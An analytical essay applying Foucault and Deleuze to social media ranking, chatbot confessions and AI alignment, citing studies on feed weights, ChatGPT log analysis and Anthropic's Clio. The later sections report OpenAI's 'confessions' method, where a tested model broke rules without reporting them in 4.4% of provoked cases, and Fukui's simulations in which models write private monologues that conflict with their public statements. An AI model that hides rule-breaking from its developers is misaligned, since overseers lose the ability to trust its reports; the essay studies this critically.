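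Foucault generalised the idea in *The Subject and Power* (1982), using "conduct" to mean both leading others and behaving oneself. To govern, he wrote, is "to structure the possible field of action of others". A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till governs its customers in this sense. He added that power exists only over people who could act otherwise. A man in chains is physically constrained, which is not a power relation, and if nobody could ever refuse, power would be no different from pushing an object.

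*‘The Subject and Power’* (Villadsen, 2024), a commentary written four decades after the essay, connects this definition with Foucault's 1979 lectures. The lectures discussed American free-market economists who treated even criminals as people weighing gains against losses. A government following their advice could make burglary less profitable without trying to reform any burglar. Villadsen calls a person governed this way "flat" because nobody needs to know about his conscience.

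### Deleuze's societies of control

Rouvroy and Berns also drew on *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (Deleuze, 1990), an essay by Foucault's friend Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze argued that the closed institutions Foucault had studied were giving way to looser forms of control. He compared schools, barracks and factories to moulds that each give people a fixed shape, with people starting again when they move to the next. The newer control works by "modulation", like a mould that keeps changing while the material is still inside it. Factory wages were fairly stable, but a modern company varies each person's pay with performance and sets colleagues against one another. Continuous assessment likewise replaces the examination, so people never finish being assessed.

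Deleuze borrowed his best-known illustration from his frequent co-author Félix Guattari. Guattari imagined a city where people open barriers with an electronic card, which might fail on a given day or between certain hours. The barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everyone is and lets them through or blocks them. The computer handles each person as a "dividual", a collection of data that it can divide and recombine.

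A feed fits the idea of modulation well, since its order differs between users and changes from one visit to the next. Deleuze's forecasts were less accurate. He wrote that everyone knew prisons and schools were finished, but twenty years later American prisons held about twice as many people. He also regarded the change from such institutions to modulation as a mutation of capitalism, from making goods to selling them, and called marketing the new instrument of social control. On that view, a critique of capital would already include most of the points about a feed that one could draw from a critique of accumulated knowledge.

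### Three steps and two claims

Rouvroy and Berns divide algorithmic governmentality into three steps. First, companies and governments collect data in bulk and by default, often before they know what they will use it for. People leave these traces behind without exactly giving them away, and each trace is so trivial that hardly anyone objects. Second, software searches the data for correlations, without the hypothesis a traditional statistician would start from, and the patterns it finds become profiles. Third, an organisation uses the profiles to anticipate what people will do and acts in advance, increasingly by changing their surroundings. The steps overlap because people's reactions to the changed surroundings are new data.

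Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and sees a price of €180. She finds nothing cheaper on other sites, and when she returns half an hour later the price is €230. The airline has profiled her as a captive customer and expects her to buy quickly, before the fare rises again. On another computer, the price is still €180. Rouvroy and Berns call her purchase a reflex that cuts short the forming of a desire. They don't name the airline or give any measurements. Even if the story is true, their interpretation is open to doubt, because a traveller who buys because she expects another rise has a reason for buying, though the airline has misled her.

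Rouvroy and Berns's first major claim is that this kind of government does without the average and the norm. Quetelet, the statistician who proposed the body mass index, had compared people with an "average man" whom he also treated as an ideal. A profile relates a person's data only to other data, in combinations that keep changing, so it offers no standard to live up to. Their earlier article, *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), argues that the norm, which discipline once trained bodies to follow, is now itself shaped by recorded behaviour.

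The second claim is that algorithmic government avoids people as reflective subjects. It uses fragments of data too small to mean anything to the person they come from, and applies profiles that she never sees. She never has to explain herself, as she would to a judge or a confessor. In a 2014 talk, Rouvroy said that it affects people "at the level of reflex rather than at the level of reflexivity" (Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), in *The Digital Regime of Truth*).

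It is unclear how strong a claim Rouvroy and Berns are making. In 2010 they allowed that people's capacity to reflect does not disappear, and in 2013 they rejected as too simple the idea that technology dissolves the individual. On a modest reading, they are saying that the system doesn't take people's reasons into account. But they also write that statistical norms seem to make disobedience impossible. If that were literally true, a feed would have no power over its users in the sense Foucault described in 1982, because users could not act otherwise. The modest reading is therefore better for anyone who wants the theory to stay consistent with Foucault, and it is also easier to test.

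### The arithmetic of a feed

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, software gathers posts that might interest them. Twitter's system in 2023 started with about 1,500. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts, for each post, how likely this user is to click on it, reply to it or share it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest score at the top:

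score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share)

Suppose a feed can show a user either a neighbour's explanation of the new bus timetable or a jibe at the political party she dislikes. To rank posts, the company counts a click as 1 point and a share as 5, and it is deciding whether a reply should count as 10 or 2.

| | Bus timetable | Political jibe |
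|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a share | 4% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts 10 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.95 |
| Score if a reply counts 2 | 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.52 | 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.47 |

The jibe comes first if a reply has a weight of 10, and the timetable comes first if the weight is 2. The order changes at a weight of 3. The user's habits and the predictions about her are the same in both cases, so the jibe's position depends partly on the company's decision about how much replies count. Saying that the algorithm gives her what she wants leaves out that decision.

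Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and its documentation soon listed the weights for each predicted action. A predicted like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. A predicted reply that the author was likely to respond to counted 75, and a predicted report counted −369. An angry reply counted the same as a friendly one, unless the system also predicted that the user would report the post.

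Ranking also produces the records for the next round of training, as the welfare checks did. If the company puts the jibe first, the jibe may collect dozens of replies while the timetable, which fewer people see, collects none. Engineers can correct for a post's position, or show some posts at random to find out how people would have responded without the ranking.

### What people click and what they want

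A click records what someone did, and a company can observe it far more easily than it can ask whether the person was glad to see the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the difference between the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected about ten posts from the top of each person's ranked feed and about ten from the same person's feed sorted newest first. The participants then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

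Posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in a newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall. But they liked its political posts less than the newest-first ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and said that its choices made them feel worse about their political opponents.

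This supports the modest version of the claim about reflection, at least for politics. The ranking was based on what people did and took little account of what they thought of it afterwards. This doesn't show that people had lost the ability to judge, since they each judged about twenty posts when asked. Some of the recorded actions also involved thought. A person may click without thinking, but writing a reply usually takes some thought, and Twitter gave replies far more weight than likes.

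The researchers also estimated what would happen if a feed ranked posts by users' survey answers. This reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but it might have strengthened echo chambers because people tended to prefer posts from their own side. Asking people what they want therefore lets their considered judgement affect the ranking, but it does not guarantee a better-informed public. Survey answers can also be unreliable, since some people will say they want the bus timetable because it sounds more respectable.

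### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation, whereas Milli and her colleagues had only compared feeds. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds as they loaded. The researchers used a language model to find political posts that showed strong hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. Comparison groups used the extension without the re-ranking.

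The participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were about 2.5 points colder. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party ordinarily take about three years to change this much. Two points out of a hundred is a small change, though, and we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have lasted or grown.

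This experiment supports the third of the three steps most strongly. The researchers changed people's feelings about the other party by reordering posts that others had written, without trying to persuade anyone that the party was decent. These volunteers had agreed to take part, but a company could do the same to its users without telling them.

But the experiment does not show that people reacted by reflex. Rouvroy and Berns emphasise signals that computers can process regardless of meaning, and an engagement score works that way. But a post calling for violence against Democrats affects a reader because she understands it, and the extension also had to sort posts by what they meant. Participants may have thought carefully about everything they read and drawn sensible conclusions from an unrepresentative selection, just as a juror who hears only the prosecution's witnesses can reason well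 and still convict an innocent man. If so, the power lies in choosing what people see, and asking them to reflect harder on it would do little good.

### People who notice the ranking

Interviews usually involve few people, but they are better for finding out how people understand a feed, which neither experiment was designed to do. In a 2015 study whose title begins *"I Always Assumed That I Wasn't Really That Close to [Her]"*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom had not known that Facebook filtered what they saw. Some had noticed that a friend's posts no longer appeared and concluded that the friend was avoiding them.

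These users had reflected, but they mistook a company's decision for a friend's and revised their view of the friendship. The harm is perhaps more accurately described as this kind of mistake than as a reflex. This partly supports Rouvroy and Berns's argument, because nobody can question a ranking without knowing that it exists. The researchers then showed the participants their filtered and unfiltered feeds side by side. Several were upset at first, but most came to accept the filtering, and some months later many were using Facebook's settings more actively.

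People who know about the ranking often try to influence it, which is an example of Hacking's looping effect. Bucher, in *The Algorithmic Imaginary* (2017), interviewed 25 Facebook users, some of whom timed and worded their posts so that more people would see them. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021). Many believed that TikTok suppressed posts by people from marginalised groups, so they liked, shared and commented on such posts to raise their ranking.

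Bucher looked for people who had already commented publicly on Facebook's algorithm, so her interviews can't show how common such tactics are. Rouvroy and Berns could also reply that these tactics only help to refine a user's profile, as they argue even a deviation from it does. A TikTok user who likes posts as a protest does give the company more data about herself, but she also changes the content of that data. If the ranking then shows her more of the posts she wanted to support, it has responded to a considered choice, although the system cannot distinguish that choice from a whim. Her real disadvantage is that she cannot check whether her tactic worked, because she cannot compare her feed with the one she would otherwise have had.

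### The weight as a norm

The interviews provide no evidence about the other large claim, that algorithmic government has no norm, but the way the feed scores posts is evidence against it. A company that counts a reply as much as ten clicks has set a standard for what a good post is, and every post is ranked by that standard. A weighted target is therefore a norm in the same sense as the standard in Foucault's examinations.

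People also chose these weights and argued about them. *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Staff warned that this could favour offensive material. Facebook cut the value of the angry face in stages, to zero in 2020. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

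Ranking still relies on averages. If the model is well calibrated, a 6% chance of a reply is an average over similar cases in the past. The model replaces Quetelet's single average over a large population with many averages over small groups of cases. Twitter's engineers also used averages to set the weights. According to the company's documentation, they first chose weights so that each kind of response would contribute about equally to the score on average, and later adjusted them to improve the company's own measures of success.

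Rouvroy and Berns said that they did not mean to deny that designers have intentions. Rouvroy (2020) goes further in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, saying that algorithmic government optimises "objective functions", the formulas a system is built to maximise, and that industrial interests now determine them. She still holds that the idea of the average disappears, which is plausible as a description of the reader's experience. Nobody tells the woman who scrolls past the bus timetable that she has replied to fewer posts than normal, and she has no target to meet.

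The people who write the posts, by contrast, can see how many responses each one gets. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) cites an internal report on the effects of Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to comments and shares. According to the report, the social media team of a Polish political party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The team had seen its results, worked out what the ranking rewarded and adjusted its conduct. This is close to what Foucault called discipline, and it required a good deal of reflection.

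The critique of capital explains much of this case. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its staff choose weights to keep them there. Rouvroy remarks, in her text with Stiegler, that algorithmic government and advanced capitalism are closely complicit. Yet a public broadcaster with no advertising would also need weights if it ranked its programmes for each viewer. It would have to decide whether finishing a documentary counts for more than starting three comedies, and it would hold a record of what everybody had watched.

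European law gives users some control over the ranking, though not over the weights. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must state the main criteria they use, and the largest must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but returned users to the profiled one when they closed and reopened the app. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both platforms. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed, and the company said it would appeal.

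## Confiding in a chatbot

According to Rouvroy and Berns, people governed by algorithm are never asked to explain themselves. With chatbots, people are explaining themselves again. They write to ChatGPT in full sentences about their marriages, debts and symptoms, and the company that runs it stores what they write. Foucault had a theory about why people tell such things and who gains power when they do.

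### The repressive hypothesis

*The Will to Knowledge* begins by questioning what Foucault called the "repressive hypothesis", a history that many of the book's first readers took for granted. According to this history, people spoke fairly frankly about sex until the seventeenth century. The bourgeoisie then confined it to the parents' bedroom and imposed silence, because capitalism depended on workers not wasting their energy on pleasure, and only recently had anyone begun to speak freely again. Foucault asked whether repression grew from the seventeenth century onwards, whether power works mainly by forbidding things, and whether the people who denounce repression have broken with it or belong to the same history.

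Foucault acknowledged that societies had banned sexual acts and words, but he saw the bans as a small part of a much larger effort to make people talk. After the Council of Trent in the sixteenth century, Catholic manuals told priests to ask less explicit questions but told believers to examine far more of themselves, including their dreams. Eighteenth-century governments began to study ages at marriage and the use of contraception, for the reasons he grouped under biopower. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists filled files with patients' accounts of their desires. Foucault conceded that the fullest kind of confession could hardly have applied to more than a tiny elite, because most Catholics rarely went to confession. The manuals are therefore better evidence of what the church wanted to hear than of what most people said.

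The book also explains why frank talk feels like freedom. If we believe power silences people, anyone who speaks seems to defy it. Foucault called this the "speaker's benefit". He thought this view was backwards, because in a confession the power lies with the listener, who asks for the truth and then judges, forgives or consoles. One of his examples was a man who joined the Serbian resistance and had to write his life story for his superiors. Without looking at the pages he handed in, they told him to start again and tell the truth.

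Foucault's usual word for confession was *aveu*. The philosopher Philippe Büttgen points out that it has a broader meaning than the French *confession* and avoids its religious associations. *Aveu* also covers what a suspect admits to a judge.

### How confession became scientific

A private confession makes poor scientific evidence because nobody else can check it. Foucault listed five ways nineteenth-century doctors got around this problem, and chatbots match some of them much more closely than others.

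Doctors turned the prompting into a clinical technique, using questionnaires, hypnosis and free association, and read the patient's story as a set of symptoms. OpenAI now trains its models to read conversations for symptoms too. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped ChatGPT to recognise distress.

Doctors also believed that sex could cause almost any illness, which justified asking about everything. Chatbot companies have no such theory and hardly need one, because users have a practical reason to disclose personal details. A woman who asks about her headaches will probably get better advice if she mentions her sleep, her drinking and her divorce.

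The closest match is with what Foucault called latency, the idea that the truth about sex was hidden even from the patient. OpenAI describes "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or harm to others that becomes clear only over time. The signs may be spread across many otherwise ordinary messages, and the person who wrote them may not have noticed a pattern.

If patients could not see the truth about themselves, somebody had to interpret what they said, and doctors claimed that role. A program can now do a version of this. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of a company's chat records, researchers had a language model read all of a user's conversations and write a short profile of that person, which they used to help sort each conversation by subject. The profile resembles a case file, though the researchers reported only the final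 totals.

Finally, doctors came to treat confessing as a cure. Some companies sell chatbots as therapy on the same principle, and trials have begun to test it.

### What companies learn from the logs

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how often people confide in the chatbot. They analysed 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The economist David Deming, a co-author, explained on his blog, forklightning, that GPT-5 sorted individual messages into categories, with the ten previous messages available as context. The team checked the model's labels against human judgements of chats from a public collection.

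Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Deming contrasted this with a magazine article that had used online forums to name therapy and companionship as the top use of such software. But 1.9% of the total in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* is about 47 million messages a day. The category also leaves out a good deal. A separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), used conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It points out that OpenAI's category for seeking information covers everything from celebrity trivia to interpreting symptoms. Someone who asks what a lump in her breast might be has confided in the chatbot, but the 1.9% probably doesn't include her message.

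In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the number at over a million people. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who had no suicidal plans, it would flag about 800,000 people a week by mistake, which is two thirds of the estimated total. Even if the true figure is only a third of the estimate, about 400,000 people a week, that is far more than a doctor or priest is likely to hear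 from in a lifetime.

Anthropic studies the logs of its chatbot Claude with a system called Clio. Suppose a man asks Claude how to tell his wife that he has lost his job. According to *Clio* (2024), a language model first extracts a few features of the conversation, such as its language and topic. It might describe the topic as "advice on telling a partner about job loss", leaving out names. Software then converts that description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together. Another model writes a title for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can explore.

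Clio also has a model grade each group's summary for privacy, from 1 for direct identifiers such as names to 5 for general details only. These precautions may not be enough. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of summary.

Foucault wrote that psychiatrists had made a "herbal" of people's pleasures, like a botanist's catalogue of plants. Clio makes a similar catalogue of requests, in which the man who lost his job appears only as part of a group. OpenAI's safety software, by contrast, has to pick out individuals. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a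 message is. The company also describes research on making ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, which would require the system to keep a record of the person.

### Courts and advertisers

Foucault observed that for centuries confessions left no archive, because priests kept no record of them. Doctors later began to store them. Chatbot companies store them by default, under rules that they write and can change. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Since 2025, Anthropic has kept consumers' chats for up to five years if the user allows it to train on them, and for about 30 days otherwise.

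A court can override these promises. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from people who were not parties to the case. In February 2026 another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Since 1996 the United States Supreme Court has protected what patients tell their psychotherapists, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with a chatbot should have similar protection.

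Advertising is the newest use of chatbot conversations. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries outside Europe. Two months later, OpenAI started testing advertisements on its free and cheapest American plans and matched them to the subject of the chat. It said that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. Meta made a similar promise about subjects such as religion and sexual orientation. However, software must classify a conversation as being about depression to keep advertisements out of it, so even this safeguard adds to what the company knows.

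The critique of capital easily explains the advertisements. Foucault treated the long labour of confession as a separate process that ran alongside the forms of work that "ensured the accumulation of capital". He seems to have been right to separate the two, because even a chatbot without advertising would need the safety records.

### Three ways in which the comparison fails

Nobody makes people talk to ChatGPT. Users open the conversation, pick the subject and can leave or lie. By contrast, the church in 1215 ordered every Christian to confess at least once a year, and the partisan could not refuse to write his life story. Foucault argued that people can also confess voluntarily because they have absorbed an old command to tell everything so deeply that they no longer feel it as a command. His naive example was an anonymous Victorian who filled eleven volumes with his sexual adventures,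 apparently for his own pleasure. The same may be true of some people who confide in chatbots. But if both forced and voluntary confessions are evidence of the command, it is hard to say what would be evidence against it. A simpler explanation is that people confide in a chatbot because it is free, available at any hour and unlikely to repeat what they say to people they know.

Often, no human hears the confession. The comparison can survive this, because Foucault allowed that the listener might be only virtually present, but he did assume that somebody with authority would eventually judge. With a chatbot, somebody sometimes does. OpenAI said in 2025 that its staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may inform the police, but that it did not report cases of self-harm. That June it banned a Canadian user over violent chats but did not tell the police.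 The following February, the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Much of the criticism that followed was that the company had known and done too little, so people do sometimes want a listener with power.

Foucault's listener also says little and draws authority from silence, whereas ChatGPT talks at length, tends to agree, and reminds people that it is not a doctor. It cannot absolve people or commit them to hospital. The company holds that authority, using classifiers to decide what kind of conversation is taking place and what happens next, usually without telling the user. Foucault's theory therefore fits the processing of the logs rather well, but fits the conversation itself only loosely.

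### Does confiding help?

Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may find all this beside the point, and there is some evidence that chatbots can help. In March 2025 Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had built for treatment. They recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list. Among participants with depression, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more in the Therabot group. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

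The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot is better than a self-help book or a weekly call from a volunteer. Human staff also monitored the conversations, and stepped in 15 times out of concern for someone's safety and 13 times to correct inappropriate chatbot responses.

General chatbots have done less well. In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to become less dependent on the chatbot. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, but they may have been lonely to begin with. Later that year, Moore, Grabb and colleagues found that some therapy chatbots gave plain factual answers to questions that hinted at suicidal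 intent. Hull and colleagues followed about 300 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, and reported falls in depression and anxiety that lasted ten weeks. Their study had no control group, and people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway.

A purpose-built, supervised chatbot probably helps some people, at least for a few weeks. This is consistent with Foucault, who wrote that confession "unburdens" the person who makes it, but it counts against concluding from his theory that confiding is bad for people. To some extent, people can also get the benefit without the archive. A therapist's patient gets relief without giving up legal protection, and nothing in the Therabot results suggests that a chatbot has to keep a transcript for five years to help.

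### Models that criticise themselves

Some writers have reversed the comparison and claimed that AI companies make the models confess. "Alignment training" covers the methods developers use to try to make a model behave as they intend. One method, Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, does include a step that looks like self-examination.

The researchers began with a model that would help with almost anything and gave it harmful requests, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. After it answered, they drew a principle from a written list and asked the model to use it to identify what was harmful in its answer, then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this with other principles and trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and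 these choices supplied the reward for further training.

The self-criticism matters less than the comparison with confession suggests. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With larger models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked almost as well.

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method it called "confessions". After a model answers, it must write a separate report that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed them, and mentions any shortcuts. Another model grades the report only for honesty. Admitting to a broken rule cannot lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has less to gain from hiding it. OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke a rule without reporting it in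 an average of 4.4% of cases.

The name "confession" fits OpenAI's report in one respect, since a Catholic priest may not use what he hears against the penitent, and OpenAI deliberately separated the report from the training that shapes the model's answers. But penance is supposed to change the sinner, whereas the report is meant to tell the developers what happened. That makes it closer to the report that Foucault's prefect owed the state. Engineers can also check it against what the model did, which gives it an advantage over most confessions.

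### Fukui's simulations

The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui makes a much stronger claim in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), where he argues that alignment works like *exagoreusis*, a practice of Christian monks. *The Bio-Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Vachnadze, 2024) explains *exagoreusis* as saying everything about one's thoughts and conduct. The practice belongs to what Foucault, in *The Subject and Power* and his 1978 lectures, called "pastoral power". He traced this power to the Christian idea of the priest as a shepherd, who governs by caring for the whole flock and for each sheep, and who has to know people's thoughts to care for their souls. On Fukui's account, the model judges itself against principles that it cannot tell apart from its own character, and the result is "iatrogenesis", harm caused by treatment. Fukui has treated sexual offenders for two decades, and he compares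 the models to patients who learn to give a perfect account of their crimes without changing.

His evidence comes from 262 simulations. In each one, four copies of language models lived together in an imaginary research institute for seven days and discussed increasingly uncomfortable subjects, including their sexual lives and whether to expel a member. At every turn, a model had to choose between speaking to the group, whispering to one member, and writing a private monologue. Fukui counted the share of monologues, words about sex, and "protective" words, and combined them into two indices. Here z means the number of standard deviations above the average:

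pathology index = z(monologues) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words)

dissociation index = z(monologues) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

In 141 of the simulations, Fukui tested censorship with the four commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. A filter blocked one member's remarks about sex, openly in some simulations and without telling anyone in others. The pathology index was higher under hidden than under open censorship in seven of eight combinations of model and language (English or Japanese), for which Fukui gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035. That calculation treats the eight results as independent, but the four models shared simulated rooms and reacted to one another.

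Compared with no censorship, hidden censorship had its largest effect on Claude in Japanese, at 1.98 standard deviations. Only this comparison, out of eight, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-4o and Grok-2 in Japanese, the index was higher without censorship, by 1.48 and 1.19 standard deviations. The uncensored groups contained four copies of one model, whereas the censored groups were mixed, so either the censorship or the mix of models could have caused the results.

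The other 121 simulations are the ones that bear on confession. They used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.3, with three levels of instruction. Some groups had no safety instructions, some had Meta's standard safety prompt, and some had that prompt plus six ethical principles and an order to check every response against them. Fukui reports these averages for the dissociation index:

| Instructions | Japanese, hidden censorship | Japanese, no censorship | English, hidden censorship | English, no censorship |
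|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.69 | −1.30 | −0.23 | −2.41 |
| Standard safety prompt | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.58 | 0.23 |
| Prompt, principles and self-checking | 1.72 | 1.23 | 1.64 | 1.35 |

The differences between the top and bottom rows are large, from 1.20 to 4.24 standard deviations. Fukui describes the change from no instructions to the standard prompt as negligible and suspects that self-checking, his equivalent of *exagoreusis*, caused a sudden shift, but his figures don't show this. Averaged over the four columns, the index rises from −1.41 with no instructions to −0.05 with the standard prompt and 1.49 with the principles and self-checking, so the standard prompt raised it almost as much as the principles and self-checking did together.

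### Is this pastoral power?

A more basic problem is that the dissociation index goes up when a group uses fewer sexual words and more protective ones, as it would if it followed safety instructions. The principles in Fukui's heaviest set of instructions, listed in a later paper, include human dignity and a ban on sexually explicit content. A group that wrote no more monologues than average, but was 0.75 standard deviations above average on protective words and 0.75 below on sexual ones, would score 1.5, about the same as the most heavily instructed groups. The share of monologues also rose, but a model told to check its responses may simply use the monologue to do the checking.

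Fukui acknowledges several of these difficulties. He devised the dissociation index after seeing the pattern it measures, and he calls for a preregistered replication. He also notes that he varied only the models' instructions and not their training. This is a serious gap in an argument about Constitutional AI, which is a training method, and Llama was not trained with it.

His later work mostly narrows the claim. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) compared four models and found the expected pattern of dissociation only in Llama, using data from an earlier study. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the heavy instructions had no significant effect on the index (p = 0.379) but reduced the number of words that suggest deliberation by about one standard deviation.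 In a second paper titled *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), giving safety instructions to more members of a group lowered the pathology index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. This difference is a good reason to test safety measures in more than one language, but it fits poorly with the theory that alignment by its nature produces pathology.

I don't think the data support the pastoral reading. A shepherd's power depends on believers who fear for their souls. Fukui would need to show that the models have something comparable at stake, and he grants that they have no motives in the human sense. His theory would also count any objection from the model as a failure of alignment, which makes resistance impossible by definition, and no simulation could test that.

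The monologues also cannot show what goes on inside a model. The model produces them on request, just like its public remarks, and a model trained on novels can write an anguished inner voice for a character in a cruel situation. Fukui classified 67% of the monologues in one sample as expressing conflict with what the model had just said in public, but the sample came from five simulations. When the Sonnet groups reviewed a software specification, they found at least one of the planted errors every time, whatever their instructions. Fukui concludes that their inner states were distorted in a way that their work did not reveal, but one would expect the same result if nothing was distorted.

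Better evidence would have to come from measurements inside the network, or from monologues that predicted how a model later behaved. Fukui plans a more modest experiment that separates the six principles from the instruction to self-check, which would at least show whether telling a model to examine itself has any effect of its own.

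## Government rules on what a language model may present as true

Developers choose the principles that a chatbot follows, and two governments now seek to influence that choice. Since 2025 the United States has required the language models its agencies buy to be "truth-seeking". China requires companies to test chatbots before releasing them to the public, both on questions the chatbots should refuse and on questions they should answer. Foucault described arrangements of this kind in universities, armies and newspapers.

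### The regime of truth

In *Truth and Power*, an interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino published in 1977, Foucault argued that every society has a "regime of truth". He meant the kinds of statement it accepts as true, how it separates true from false, the methods it respects for finding things out, and the people it authorises to say what is true. Airlines reroute their planes when a forecaster at a weather service predicts a storm, but they wouldn't do so for a farmer who predicted it from an aching knee, even if the farmer was right.

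Foucault thought that in Western societies this regime centred on science. Industry and government constantly demand scientific results, schools and the media spread them, and a few large institutions control most of their production. He also thought that capitalism could not have developed without this regime, and that socialist countries used much the same one. He didn't say whether this was true of China, because he knew little about it.

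Foucault's inaugural lecture covered several controls on speech besides the will to truth. Prohibition limits what people may say, when they may say it and who may speak. A joke may be acceptable in a pub but not at a funeral, and only certain people may certify a death. The division between reason and madness once made a madman's testimony and contracts worthless, although people sometimes searched his words for hidden truths. Foucault thought this division survived in psychiatry, where the doctor listens to the patient but the two still speak from different positions.

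The other controls work from inside discourse. Commentary lets people say something new as long as they present it as the meaning of an existing text, as a judge does with a statute. The author is a control because readers group writings under one name and hold that person responsible for them. In medieval science, the author's name was a reason to believe a claim, but since the seventeenth century science has relied on it less and literature has relied on it more. A discipline such as botany sets conditions that a statement must meet before botanists will consider whether it is true.

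Some of Foucault's controls on discourse fit chatbots well. A chatbot's refusal to answer is a plain case of prohibition. Its answers also have no obvious author, so a reader can't tell whose claims they are. The exclusion of mad people's speech fits worst, because engineers silence nobody when they call a model's false statements "hallucinations" and discard them.

### What the United States asks of vendors

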